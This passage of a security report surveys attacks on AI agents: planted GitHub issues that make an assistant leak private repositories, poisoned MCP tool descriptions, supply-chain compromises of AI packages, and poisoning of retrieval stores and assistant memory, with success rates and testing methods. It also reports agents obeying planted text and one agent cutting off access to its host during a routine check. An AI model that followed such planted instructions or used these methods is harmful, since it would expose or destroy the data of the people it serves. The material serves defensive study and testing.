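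Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found, as invisible characters, in a link for the user to click. The flaw was reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a later attack, by the security firm Varonis, that needed one click on a link. According to TechRadar, one of the three flaws behind it was that a Bing service made web requests on the attacker's behalf, which bypassed the content security policy. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated this flaw too, but any other approved site that fetches addresses on request could be used the same way.

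### The public issue that exposed private repositories

EchoLeak took expert work because Microsoft had tried to close the channel for sending data out. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that achieved the same result through a channel that was already open.

Invariant Labs, a security firm, used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, in a public GitHub repository. The researchers filed an issue that contained instructions, then acted as the account's owner and asked the assistant to look at the open issues.

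The assistant read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, his salary and his plan to move to South America. The researchers invented this scenario for the demonstration but used real tools.

One tool server met all three of Willison's conditions, since it could read strangers' issues, read private code, and publish. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, because the owner's account was entitled to make every call. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but the researchers say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. To catch the attack, a user who did read each request would still have had to notice that opening a private repository had nothing to do with a public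 list of issues.

Invariant Labs published one successful run, so the case proves that the route exists without showing how often it works.

### Harmless calls that do harm together

A programmer might ask an assistant to read an issue, open a private repository or propose a change, and none of these requests would look suspicious. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for sequential tool attack chaining, studies how harmless-looking requests can combine to cause harm. In one example, an attacker asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to clear out all compressed files to save space. Each request seems routine, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

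The attacker in this study is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, and doesn't plant instructions in documents. The study therefore concerns what an agent will do with its tools once someone can instruct it. Some of its cases aren't escalation as defined here, because a user who can already delete a file gains no new ability when an agent deletes it for them.

The researchers generated the attacks automatically. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful. Another ran the calls in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. A third wrote innocent-sounding requests that would lead to every call except the last. The researchers gave the agent under test these requests and their results as an earlier conversation. A fourth model then had up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the final call.

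The tests used 483 cases against agents built on eight models. An attack counted as successful if a judging model found that the agent had fully carried out the harmful final action. On average, 80.0% succeeded on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. The agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

The chain explains only part of the method's success. In 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried the final request alone, without the invented history. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method.

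Attacks succeeded much less often with real MCP tools for handling files and browsing the web, where the attacker could see the tools' descriptions but not the data behind them. Prepared chains succeeded in 35.5% of tasks, and an attacking model that improvised succeeded in 12.5%. This comparison covers only 32 tasks and one model, GPT-4.1.

The percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The newest of the eight models date from June 2025, each figure comes from a single run, and the model that planned the attacks also served as the judge. There is better evidence that preparing a sequence helps the attacker, since prepared attacks did better than a bare request in the simulated environments and better than improvised attacks on the real tools.

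Warnings in the system prompt gave little protection. The warning that worked best on the first turn told the agent to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each call. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate had returned to 86.7%. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments kept the third-turn rate lower, at 78.1%.

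Attacks became 7 to 10 percentage points less successful when the researchers showed the attacking model the exact warning. The model started trying to argue its way around the warning, which gave the agent something to refuse, instead of letting the conversation continue naturally. A human attacker could ignore the warning, so this result is no reason to think that publishing a defence makes it stronger.

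Li and colleagues list several 2026 studies of the same pattern in coding agents, marketplaces for agent add-ons and systems that divide a task among several agents. They also cite MAGE, a monitor that tracks safety-relevant facts throughout a task. MAGE greatly reduced the success of STAC's attacks, but the test replayed fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the monitor might do better.

The problem can also arise without an attacker. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenClaw, an agent with extensive access to its host machine, for a basic security check. Each call it made was reasonable on its own, but together they changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system.

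### Where the route stops

Planted text gains the attacker little if the agent has no tool the attacker can use. The text can still cause a false answer, which may matter, but it can't make the agent act. Since December 2025, users of GitHub's MCP server have been able to load individual tools instead of whole groups (GitHub, 2025). GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the model's input, but it also lets a user who wants only summaries of issues leave out the tool that creates pull requests. Without that tool, Invariant's attack would have needed another way to get the data out.

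Vendors usually fix such leaks by closing the channel that carries data out, according to Willison, who lists more than a dozen affected products. This stops theft if the vendor finds every channel, but Copilot's history shows how hard that is in a product with many approved services. Closing these channels also doesn't stop an attacker who wants to delete records.

A check outside the model can stop the attack even when the model has followed the planted text. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Software between the agent and the server compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks any that names a different repository. This would have stopped the attack when the agent first tried to access a private repository. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. At the invented company, the equivalent rule would limit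 the assistant to one customer's records per ticket. That would block less legitimate work, because a ticket rarely concerns more than one customer.

What a check looks for matters as much as where it runs. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls to public repositories and block any that contained a secret such as a password or key. This protects credentials but wouldn't have stopped the leak of a salary.

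GitHub's Lockdown mode, which came with the December changes, checks authorship instead. In public repositories, it hides content written by anyone without permission to change the code. GitHub's server can identify who wrote each issue, while the model receives only text, so the server is the better place for this check. Lockdown mode would have kept Invariant's planted issue away from the assistant. It would also have hidden every genuine report from the public, and GitHub advises turning it off for tasks such as sorting issues from all users. A support agent has the same difficulty because its job is to read messages from strangers.

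Outside checks can have bugs too. Docker Scout lists a 2026 advisory about Lockdown mode, which could reuse one user's access information for another and let outsiders' text through. Programmers can fix a bug like that, but they can't do the same for a model's response to new wordings. Willison considers even a 95% detection rate for injections a failing grade. Some designs go further than any of these checks by keeping untrusted text from influencing the choice of tool calls at all.

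### What a tester plants and observes

To test this route, the tester writes tickets as the first of the two test customers and checks each step separately.

| Step | What the tester plants | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The application reads the text | A random marker string in a ticket | The log of the model's input |
| The model follows it | A harmless request, worded once for an AI and once for a human colleague | The model's output, including any tool call it requests |
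| The code makes the call | A request for the second customer's marker record | The database log |
| The result leaves | A request to put the marker in a reply, a link or an image address on a server that the tester runs | That server's log |

The first row takes more work to test for an assistant that searches, like Copilot. The tester plants passages on several subjects, and a colleague who hasn't seen them asks ordinary questions. The share of questions for which the assistant retrieves a planted passage measures its exposure, separately from whether the model obeys the passage.

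The test in the last row doesn't depend on the model, so it gives the same result each time. The tester can put links and images directly into the agent's output, in every format the display accepts, and see which ones the browser loads. He should then check the list of approved sites for any service that will fetch an address on request. These checks would have found the route EchoLeak used to send data out.

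*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email led the agent to search a Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's address with the data attached. The request came from the agent's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have shown nothing. Because the company's own records may be incomplete, an investigator needs the log from the server that received the data.

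If the application asks users to confirm tool calls, the tester should run the whole sequence twice, once with confirmation on and once with it set to "Always Allow". In the first run, someone who doesn't know about the test should decide whether to approve each call.

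## When a plugin, tool server or software package is compromised

An attacker who can only plant text needs a model to act on it, but one who controls a component that the application already uses, such as a plugin, tool server or software package, often doesn't need the model to do anything. The attacker may have written the component, stolen its publisher's account, or copied a genuine component.

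An attacker who controls a component can gain three powers. He can see whatever the application sends to it, which for an email tool means every email. He can influence the model, because the application puts the tool's description and results into the model's input. He can also run code with the credentials and files that the component can reach. Only the power to influence the model depends on how the model responds.

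How much of each power an attacker gets depends on where the compromised component runs. A tool server on its supplier's machines receives customers' calls and holds the tokens they have given it. A package on the company's own machine runs with the permissions of the account that started it, which may be far more than it needs. Flaws can also give a remote server access to the company's machine. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for the Model Context Protocol, includes a vulnerable version of mcp-remote, a program that connects applications to remote tool servers. According to the paper, the flaw let a malicious server run commands on the machine that had connected to it.

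### Instructions in a tool's description

An MCP server supplies a name and a plain-language description for each of its tools. The application puts these into the model's input so the model can choose which tool to use. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes tool poisoning, the firm's name for an attack in which a server hides instructions in a description. The model receives the full text as soon as the application connects to the server, while the user typically sees a simplified version.

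Invariant Labs tested this on Cursor, a programming assistant. The researchers wrote a tool that supposedly added two numbers but had an extra text field. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to fill that field with the contents of two files: Cursor's list of MCP servers and a private key for logging in to other machines. Files like the server list often contain credentials for those servers. Cursor followed the instruction when the user asked it to add two numbers. It showed a confirmation box before calling the tool, but the box didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

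In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious one with the addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained a false rule about how to send email. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. The attacker's tool did not have to run. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing.

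Shadowing works because the descriptions from every server go into the same model input, and nothing confines a description to its own tool. A tool server may therefore influence how the model uses every other tool the agent can call. This is another confused deputy problem, but the attacker is a tool supplier rather than a stranger who writes a ticket.

A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The firm recommends pinning, in which the application stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved description and refuses to run the tool if the hash changes. Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. It also doesn't cover the tool's results, which normally differ from one call to the next.

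### How often poisoned descriptions work

Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it succeeded. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 20 model settings, using tools from 45 real MCP servers.

The researchers generated poisoned tool descriptions with language models and checked them by hand. In each test, they put one into the system prompt beside the server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary user request, and recorded the tool call it produced. An attack counted as successful if the model used a genuine tool for the malicious action. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, although the counts for its three kinds of attack add up to 1,497.

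| What the poisoned description does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Offers a function the user asks for, but has the model call a different tool for something harmful | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background rule and adds a harmful call to an unrelated task | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument, such as the recipient, in a call the user wanted | 46.7% |

Averaged over all the settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted instruction.

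Changing an argument probably works best because the agent still calls the right tool for the user's request. A monitor that checks only which tool the agent calls would miss the change. The monitor also has to compare the recipient or file name with the request.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for every size of Qwen3 they tested, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. But Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b with reasoning on or off, and attacks succeeded much less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%) than against GPT-4o-mini (61.8%).

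The success rate is also an imperfect measure of danger. In 18.9% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model called the poisoned tool itself. They counted this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but an attacker who runs that tool would still receive whatever the model sent it. The tests also ended at the tool call, which a permission check or an attentive user might still have blocked in a real application. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

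When the researchers moved instructions written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate fell to 0.1% or less. The model receives a tool result just before it acts, but it receives many tool descriptions at the start, so text planted in a description has to specify when it applies. A team that tests tool descriptions with its ordinary injection texts could wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

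### A copied email tool

The postmark-mcp package is the simplest real case because the attacker only needed to see emails. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, had an MCP server on GitHub. Somebody copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the copy differed from the original by one line.

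Koi Security, which discovered the theft, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added the line that made the package publisher's address a hidden recipient of every email. Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms this sequence and adds that the company had never published its MCP server on npm. This was a rug pull carried out in code instead of a tool's description, and anyone who reviewed an early version when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

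The model did nothing unusual either. It called the tool to send an email to the right person, and the tool sent it with a copy to the thief. An injection detector would have found nothing to flag, nor would a monitor that compared the agent's calls with the user's request. The extra recipient was visible only in the package's code or in the outgoing email.

Stolen email can give an attacker access to other accounts. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* lists password reset links among the exposed messages, and an attacker who opens one before the account's owner does may be able to take over the account. ThaiCERT dates the bad version to 17 September 2025 and says the package was downloaded more than 1,643 times before its removal. The download count is an upper limit on the number of users affected, since some downloads were of clean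 versions and one user can download a package many times. Removing the package from npm did not affect copies already installed.

### A chatbot's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software firm Salesloft that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases, by giving Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one online service use an account at another without the password.

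Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate the theft of these tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took customers' tokens, which gave access to the customers' data without an attack on their own systems.

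*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and cloud keys, so the Google researchers concluded that the attacker was mainly after credentials. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.

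Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected customers, published a day-by-day account of the intrusion. The intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, and over the next few days counted the records and checked how fast they could be extracted. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens when it searched the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

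Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after it had ended. It also found in its logs that the same intruder had tried on 9 August to use a token that belonged to one of Cloudflare's customers. The attempt failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where he got the token, but suggests he may have taken it from another Drift customer. If so, he was already using one victim's data to try to get into another's account.

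Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations whose data may have been exposed. The Hacker News also reported that, by early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed they were among them. Cloudflare also puts the number of victims in the hundreds.

Drift was an AI product, but none of these accounts mentions anyone manipulating its model. The intruder wanted the tokens Drift held, and a chatbot without AI could have held the same ones. The spread stopped at the boundary between Drift and Salesloft's main application. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main application and verified that Drift's systems were separate from it.

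### An issue title and a release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. In December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue on the project's GitHub page and helped to sort it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, worked out how a stranger could get from there to the credentials for publishing Cline itself:

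1. **Issue to agent.** The workflow put the issue's title directly into the model's input. A title could therefore carry instructions.
2. **Agent to build machine.** By following them, the agent would run the attacker's code on a temporary machine. The workflow had little authority there: it could read the repository and write to issues, but not change code.
3. **Build machine to shared cache.** GitHub keeps a cache of files that a project's workflows reuse. The attacker could fill it until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then store his own under the same names.
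4. **Cache to release process.** Cline's nightly release loaded files from that cache. The attacker's code would then run in a workflow that held the publishing tokens.
5. **Tokens to users.** The tokens for the nightly version could also publish the ordinary release.

Every workflow on the main branch could write to the cache, including workflows that weren't meant to use it. Like the shared notes at the invented company, the cache was a data store that connected a weak component to a powerful one. A review of the sorting agent's GitHub permissions would have missed this connection and looked reassuring.

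Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response from the developers despite several reminders, and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The management page then showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

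The exposed token still worked, and on 17 February an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, the agent with extensive access to its host machine. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded it about 4,000 times (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*).

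Nobody has proved that the thief got the token through an issue title. Rizwan presents the chain as something an attacker could have done. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a cache-poisoning tool that he had published himself. He considers the sorting workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The case shows that the path existed and that somebody stole a token it led to, which strongly suggests that the thief used that path.

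Sources also disagree about the harm. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. Likhith, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, argues that an agent with access to files, credentials and the command line is dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking. The serious OpenClaw flaw he cites affects only versions older than 2026.1.29, and the bad release fetched the latest version. Plate (2026), of another security firm, rates the overall impact as low. That seems right for what happened, but an attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole credentials.

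### LiteLLM and the package worms

Five weeks later, such a program did arrive through another AI package, LiteLLM. This Python package gives an application one way to call models from many suppliers, so the machines that run it tend to hold keys for several suppliers.

LiteLLM's developers believe the attack came through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in their build process, according to the company's notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. The security firm Integrity360 says the attackers then used a stolen token for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026.

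The second version was more dangerous. According to Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026), the code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the package. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, contained a file that took effect even if no program loaded the package, so installing it was enough. The malware stole credentials. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports that it also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that companies use to run their applications.

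FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, noticed it only because the attackers had made a mistake that caused their code to keep starting copies of itself until it crashed one of the company's computers. Hundreds of bots then flooded the public GitHub discussion, and someone using the project owner's account closed the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account as well. A company that relies on a project's own page for warnings may therefore not see one.

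Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. In Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload, and Willison wrote that day that the versions were available for a few hours. Even 40 minutes is enough to reach many machines, because automated build systems fetch new versions without anyone deciding to update.

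LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running it as a service, was unaffected because its build specified exact versions of everything it used. The developers paused releases and rebuilt their release process with isolated environments before publishing a clean version on 30 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

Integrity360 reports that in the days before the LiteLLM attack, between 20 and 23 March, the attackers also released CanisterWorm, a worm that spread by itself through npm packages. A package worm typically steals publishing tokens from the machines it infects and uses them to infect more packages, so every developer who installs an infected package and can publish others becomes a new source of infection.

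Some package worms in 2026 also planted files for coding assistants to read, which let the attacker influence a model as well as run code. A developer may delete the infected package but overlook a changed instruction file or an extra tool server in the assistant's settings, which the assistant would load again in the next session. Cleanup therefore has to include the files that assistants read as well as the packages.

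### What decided how far each compromise spread

The four cases involved different components and different levels of skill. How far each compromise reached depended mainly on how many users relied on the component, what its tokens could do, and how long those tokens worked.

| Case | What the attacker held | Known reach | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The code of an email tool | More than 1,643 downloads, including clean versions | From 17 September 2025 until each user removed it |
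| Salesloft Drift | Tokens for customers' accounts at other services | More than 700 potentially affected organisations | Thefts over about ten days |
| Cline | A token to publish one package | About 4,000 downloads | Token usable for eight days after the failed replacement; release available for eight hours |
| LiteLLM | A token to publish one package | Two versions | About 40 minutes, by the developers' account |

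Downloads and organisations aren't comparable units, so the table can't be used to rank the damage, but it does show that the two kinds of token spread a compromise differently. An attacker with a publishing token reaches only users who install the bad version while it is available. Drift's tokens gave immediate access to customers, who had nothing to install or decline. Pinning a version protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image but could not have protected Drift's customers.

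How far an attacker could get also depended largely on what the tokens gave access to. The email tool could leak only the messages that passed through it. Drift's connection to Cloudflare was meant to let website visitors get in touch, but it could also read the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Cline missed one token when it replaced its credentials, but was lucky that it had properly replaced the ones for its editor extension, which had five million installs. Those tokens worked for all of the publisher's extensions.

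A token that never expires stays useful to a thief until somebody revokes it, as Cline found. Before the attack, Cline published its releases through a process that tied each one to an automated build, but Plate points out that the old token let the thief bypass that process. Credentials stolen through a compromised component also keep working after the component is removed. LiteLLM's bad versions were available for the shortest time of all, but any key they took remained valid until its owner changed it.

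At most one of the four compromises involved tricking a model. The sample is too small to show what share of all attacks do, and it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and investigated. But it suggests that a company that tests its agents only for prompt injection misses much of the risk from its suppliers.

### Testing with a hostile double

A tester can measure all three powers by replacing one tool with a version he controls that takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of results. At the invented company, he might replace the tool that queries the customer database. The system's owner installs the replacement, as in any assumed-breach test, and does so in a copy of the system with invented customers and decoy credentials.

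At first the double behaves normally and records what it receives. It should need little more than a customer number to look up a customer. If the log contains the full text of tickets, the real supplier has been receiving that text too, and anyone who compromised the supplier would also receive it. The tester should also look for tokens sent with the calls and check what else they give access to.

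Next, after the company has approved the tool's description, he changes one harmless word in it. If the application accepts the change without asking anyone, a rug pull would work. The result doesn't depend on a model, so one attempt is enough.

The tester then uses the double's description to try to change how the agent uses a different tool, for example by having it save its notes under another file name. He needs many attempts. The results from *MCPTox* suggest that he should specify when the instruction applies, try altering an argument as well as adding a call, and record when the model calls the double itself. He should repeat the test with the instruction in the double's results, because a model may follow an instruction there that it ignored in the description.

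The double tests the power to run code by listing the files, credentials and network addresses that its process can reach, and by trying the decoys. If the double runs on the same host as the engineering agent, it may find the cloud credential there without involving either model.

*MCPSecBench* provides malicious servers and simulated attacks on the connection between server and application, so a team doesn't have to build everything itself. These are useful for finding known flaws in the software that connects to tools. To see what the supplier of a particular tool could do, a company has to test with a stand-in for that tool that has the same permissions.

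In the last part of the test, the tester asks the staff to disconnect the tool and revoke its tokens, measures how long they take, and then checks whether the old tokens still work. Cline's developers now check a revoked credential directly instead of relying on a management page.

The same method works for software packages. The team publishes a harmless new version of one of the company's internal packages that only reports that it has run. The reports show which machines installed it, how quickly, and under which accounts. The team then adds any unexpected machines to the access graph.

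## When a data store or an assistant's memory is poisoned

An attacker who can't take over a component may still be able to write to something the application reads later, such as a help page, a support ticket or an assistant's saved notes. Planting text there is called poisoning. The text can reach people the attacker has never dealt with, weeks after he wrote it, and steer agents with far more authority than he has.

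An attacker can poison a retrieval store or an agent's memory. Poisoning memory has a particular advantage because, according to Microsoft, the assistant treats instructions an outsider saved there as the user's own preferences.

### From a stored document to a reader's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a store and gives the model the best matches along with the question. The attacker has a goal at each stage.

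| Stage | What the application does | What the attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Adds a document to the store | Get the text in, for example by editing a public page or filing a ticket |
| Query | Takes a user's question | Guess what readers will ask |
| Ranking | Scores each stored text against the question and keeps the best few | Outscore enough of the genuine texts |
| Reading | Puts those few texts in the model's input | Get the model to believe or obey the planted text despite the others |

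To rank the stored texts, the application uses encoders, which are programs that turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a stored text *T* for a question *Q* is Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)), where *f* and *g* are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim measures how close the two lists are. The application keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores.

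In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed what they describe as the first attack of this kind. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, but can't see the store or query the application's model. His text has to rank highly for the question and also lead the model to the false answer. These aims can conflict, because a copy of the question ranks very well but doesn't answer it, and a convincing false passage may rank too low. The researchers put the question in front of a short passage that stated the false answer as fact.

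They tested 100 questions on each of three databases, which held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, and added five malicious texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. On the first database, malicious texts containing only the question were always retrieved but succeeded only 3% of the time, while those containing only the false passage succeeded 69% of the time. Joining the question to an explicit instruction to give the false answer succeeded 62% of the time. On that database, the false passage joined to the question worked better than the command did, and a detector that looks for commands would not find one in it.

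The attacker's five texts were among millions, but the application retrieved only five texts per question, and on that first database about 96% of those retrieved were the attacker's. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and proposes an attack meant to be more practical. The PoisonedRAG test also assumed that the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had copied. The EchoLeak team didn't know what Copilot's users would ask, so its email covered many subjects.

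### Persistence with and without a matching query

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways planted text can outlast a session. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in a document, email or calendar entry and has no effect until a query retrieves it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in a memory that the application loads into every session, such as ChatGPT's memories or Gemini's saved information, so no query has to retrieve it.

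Two attacks demonstrated in 2024 poisoned ChatGPT's memory. In September, a researcher showed that a web page could plant instructions there that made ChatGPT leak data from later conversations. The second attack, in October, planted an instruction to keep fetching new commands from GitHub issues, so the attacker could change what the assistant did without accessing its memory again.

Brodt and colleagues say that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees only that the model receives the text, which the model may still ignore. Many memory systems also search their entries instead of loading them all, so a poisoned memory in those systems reaches the model only when a query matches it.

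### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

Some agents save each question with the steps they took to answer it, then show the model similar past cases as worked examples. If all users share that memory, one user's questions can affect another's answers. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user could exploit this without access to the memory itself. They called the attack MINJA.

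In a medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the case to its memory. He then asks more questions with shorter and shorter explanations, and the agent keeps making the substitution because its earlier cases serve as examples. Eventually the memory holds ordinary-looking questions paired with the wrong steps. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves those cases and repeats the steps.

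The researchers tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and general knowledge questions, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with 10 or 15 attack questions for each target. On average, the agents produced the malicious steps for 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

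Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the attack was much weaker once the memory held genuine cases. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. With six genuine cases in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7% and zero. The study was small, with one pair of patients, one test question and two attack questions per attempt. Its agent also compared questions letter by letter instead of by meaning.

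Dong and colleagues also raised the number of genuine questions from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but stayed above 80% on a second set and on shopping tasks. None of those genuine questions concerned the target. Two correct cases about the targeted patient may therefore protect better than a hundred about other people, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. If so, poisoning is easiest when the store holds little about a subject, such as a new customer or product.

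### Poisoning one user's assistant

Giving each user a separate memory stops other users from writing to it directly. But the assistant still reads documents and emails from strangers, and may save some of their content to that memory.

In 2025, Microsoft's red team tested memory poisoning on an email assistant in a case study led by Giorgio Severi, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Evoke Security, a security vendor, says the attacker sends instructions that corrupt the assistant's memory, and the assistant then takes unauthorised actions such as forwarding sensitive emails to the attacker.

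Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage of this route separately on six recent models. The chance that the whole attack works is roughly

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to process. The document contains a reusable piece of text, refined by an automated search, that gets the assistant to save a false memory about the user. Some false memories were about opinions and preferences, and others were about actions, such as where to upload exported files. The researchers then started new conversations without the document.

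When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and 91.5% of the false memories about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 stored fewer when the researchers ran it in the set-ups they had built for Claude or Gemini, so much depended on the surrounding software. The later stages depended on whether the new conversation was related to the planted memory.

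| Later stage, range over six models | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieves the false memory | 90–98% | 3–18% |
| Assistant uses it, once retrieved | 42–89% | 0–17% |

For related requests, the whole attack chain succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of cases for preferences and 3.0–66.0% for actions. For unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%. Loading a poisoned memory into every session would therefore help the attacker less than it seems, because the memory rarely affects unrelated tasks.

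Claude's results show how much it helps an attacker to get a false memory saved. Claude rarely saved false memories about actions, but when one was in its input, Claude acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Claude was cautious mostly when it read the original document, and a saved memory no longer looks like text from an untrusted source.

The researchers also tried the attack on the real ChatGPT and Claude products. It planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both, but they had chosen attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. With optimised warnings in the system prompt, Claude and Gemini stored no false preferences. The warnings cut Kimi-K2.6's storage rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to them raised it to 64.6%.

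### What happens over many sessions

An assistant's memory changes as the assistant keeps working, which can bury a planted entry or multiply it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted text through long series of tasks. Severi, who led Microsoft's earlier test, is a co-author. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-Luna five open-source memory systems in turn, added the text to one tool result in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in email, travel, banking and chat.

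The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the second column, another model had refined the text for each memory system. In the last column, the agent started with about 50 genuine conversations in memory and switched between kinds of task.

| Memory system | Unrefined text | Refined text | Mixed tasks, with earlier memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
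| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

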